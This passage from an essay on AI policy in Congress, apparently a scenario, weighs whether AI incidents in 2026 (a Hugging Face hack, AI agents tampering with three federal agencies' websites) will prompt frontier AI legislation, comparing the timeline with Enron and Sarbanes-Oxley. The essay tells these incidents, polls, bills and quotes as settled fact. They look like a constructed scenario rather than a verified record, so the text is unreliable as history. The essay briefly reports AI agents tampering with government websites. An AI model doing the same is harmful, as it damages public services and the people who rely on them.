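| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, though most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Its liability section would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The bill is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, since Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

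These proposals are stricter than what their sponsors offered before the hack. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, but none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. If legislators were simply waiting for a disaster, one would expect the opposite. But the Democrats' victory probably explains some of the change, since a party about to take control can ask for more.

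Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, are also launching a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Support at that level doesn't guarantee a law. About as many Americans supported background checks for gun buyers in 2013, when Congress failed to expand them. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, doubted that Congress would ever "bite the hand that feeds it", because technology companies pay for campaigns and help write the rules.

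### How the timing compares with 2002

President Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act 240 days after Enron filed for bankruptcy. The press was reporting the Hugging Face hack by 22 July 2026, so the same interval would end on 19 March 2027. On 5 December, 136 days had passed. The same point after Enron's filing was 17 April 2002, a week before the House passed Michael Oxley's weaker bill and two months before the Sarbanes bill left committee. By this measure, Congress isn't late yet, and December was too early to conclude that near misses had failed to move it.

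The rest of the timetable looks less promising. Every bill from the current Congress lapses in early January, so the new one would have about eleven weeks to introduce a bill, pass it in both chambers and get it signed by 19 March. The House also went home before the 2026 elections without voting on a frontier AI bill, and members who have just won seats won't face voters again for two years. In July 2002, by contrast, members were four months from an election and wanted something to show voters.

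Congress's response may be better timed from WorldCom's disclosure of its fraud on 25 June 2002 than from Enron's bankruptcy, since the Sarbanes bill had stalled until then. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 35 days later. Nothing in 2026 has moved Congress in that way. Anthropic's October disclosure and the reports about government websites added incidents similar to the first, but neither was much more harmful.

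Most of what helped in 2002 is nevertheless present:

| What a reform needs | July 2002 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with losses | Ruined employees and tens of millions of shareholders | A few companies and agencies with small losses |
| Public attention | Scandals dominated business news | Strong support for guardrails, but AI rarely the main election issue |
| Someone to blame | Enron, WorldCom and Arthur Andersen | OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed many of the incidents themselves |
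| A bill | The Sarbanes bill, already out of committee | Three frontier AI proposals |
| Weak opposition | Accountants discredited, large corporations in favour | Some chief executives ask for rules, but many Republicans fear losing to China |
| The president | Called for action and signed the Act | Opposes legislation |
| A vote | Senate 97–0 | None |

The table has two large gaps, losses and presidential support, and we can't tell from 2026 alone which matters more. If Trump had backed the testing bill in September, Johnson would probably have found time for it, and Congress might have passed a law without victims. If the models had shut down a hospital instead of tampering with websites, Trump might have changed his mind, much as Bush became more demanding when the scandals of 2002 grew. Supporters of claim C could argue that a president gives way only after a disaster, but the events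 of 2026 don't show that, because no disaster has occurred.

Opponents of AI regulation have a respectable argument that it would help China. No senator in 2002 could say that honest accounting would help a foreign rival. In 2026 both sides agree that China matters but disagree about how to respond. In a post quoted by Newsweek, Amodei said he would accept a pause in development if it were verifiable and truly global. He thought that unlikely, and wanted American companies to set a slower pace under strong regulation while export controls on chips held China back. Scott and Ernst see slowing down as the danger. More victims in the United States might not change their minds, since they could reply that losing to China would create even more.

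### Whether warning shots work

People who worry about AI have long argued about whether a warning shot would lead to regulation. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, hopes it would. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down*, Carson (2026) asked Congress to act "while these incidents are still warnings". He wanted mandatory reporting of incidents during companies' internal testing and guaranteed access for outside auditors. Carson argues that Congress should act, but people who share his concern have quite different views on whether it will.

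In 2026, a near miss helped to produce a White House agreement, an investigation and stricter bills, and the announcement of a model's abilities was enough to recruit Trahan. Congress has not passed a law, which so far fits the view of some that only a disaster will work. One AI executive told Stuart Russell that nothing short of a Chernobyl would move governments, but that prediction doesn't explain the year's other responses. Solender observed that Congress now cooperates across parties mostly in crises, citing large laws that passed after the COVID-19 pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Those laws include funding for infrastructure and semiconductor factories, which had little to do with preventing another pandemic or riot, so a crisis can apparently make Congress more willing to pass laws without determining which ones.

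Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues against relying on wake-up calls, and the events of 2026 give good reasons to agree. Hawley and Blumenthal took a hack as proof that industry's own tests were not enough, while Trump responded to the same hack by praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The White House answered with voluntary audits. Attention in Congress also moved on. In the first week of December, members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about whether the company's chips had reached China illegally. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings on Nvidia once the Democrats take over, and these will compete with AI safety for time.

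The Nvidia hearings also show that Congress can become very angry at a company even when there is no identifiable victim. A recognisable executive, Jensen Huang, and a foreign rival were enough to provoke that anger. This supports John Coffee's view that villains matter, but anger at Huang is more likely to produce tighter export controls than safety tests.

Another view is that events persuade only people who are already prepared to interpret them. Most of the legislators who cited the hack fit this description. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their testing bill ten months earlier, and Trahan had already negotiated a draft. Outside Congress, Andrew Freedman, who runs the group Fathom, and his co-author Gillian Hadfield presented the incidents as an argument for independent verification within a few weeks. This agrees with Thomas Birkland's finding that a focusing event helps groups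 that are organised to use it.

The theory is hard to disprove, though, because one can say afterwards that anyone who changed their mind must have been prepared. A fairer test would be to ask the same legislators about AI before and after the hack. The Quinnipiac poll is a single result, so it can't show whether even the public's opinion moved. Preparation can also mislead people. Mullin and Marcus both suspected AI in the November outages before anyone had good evidence of it. If the FAA and the companies are right about the causes, the two men had learned to expect this kind of failure and saw it where it had not occurred. A few mistakes like that could make the next real warning easier to dismiss.

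A more hopeful argument is that, unlike past cases, AI threatens everyone, including lawmakers. Enron's collapse did not threaten senators' own pensions, but they could not escape an AI catastrophe that killed most people. Legislators may therefore act to protect themselves before any constituent is harmed.

Mancur Olson's inequality gives a rough idea of how strong this motive is. Suppose a senator puts the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and values their own life at $10 million. Their stake is then $10,000. If a law would remove the whole risk, and the senator's support makes it 1 percentage point more likely to pass, supporting it is worth $100 to them. At a 1 in 10 chance of death, it is worth $10,000, which still may not be enough to risk a primary challenge from a candidate the president supports. Legislators who fear for their children or their country have a stronger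 motive, but so did the supporters of many earlier reforms.

Belief in the danger also varies much more than exposure to it. Senator Bernie Sanders has called AI a national emergency and Trump called the idea a hoax, but a catastrophe would harm Sanders no more than Trump. AI agents tampered with the websites of three federal agencies, so the government was itself affected, yet its main response was an agreement without penalties. An incident that hurt people might persuade more of the doubters that the danger is real. A convincing test result might too, if enough of them trusted whoever ran the test. The auditors that the companies must hire by 31 December could provide such a result.
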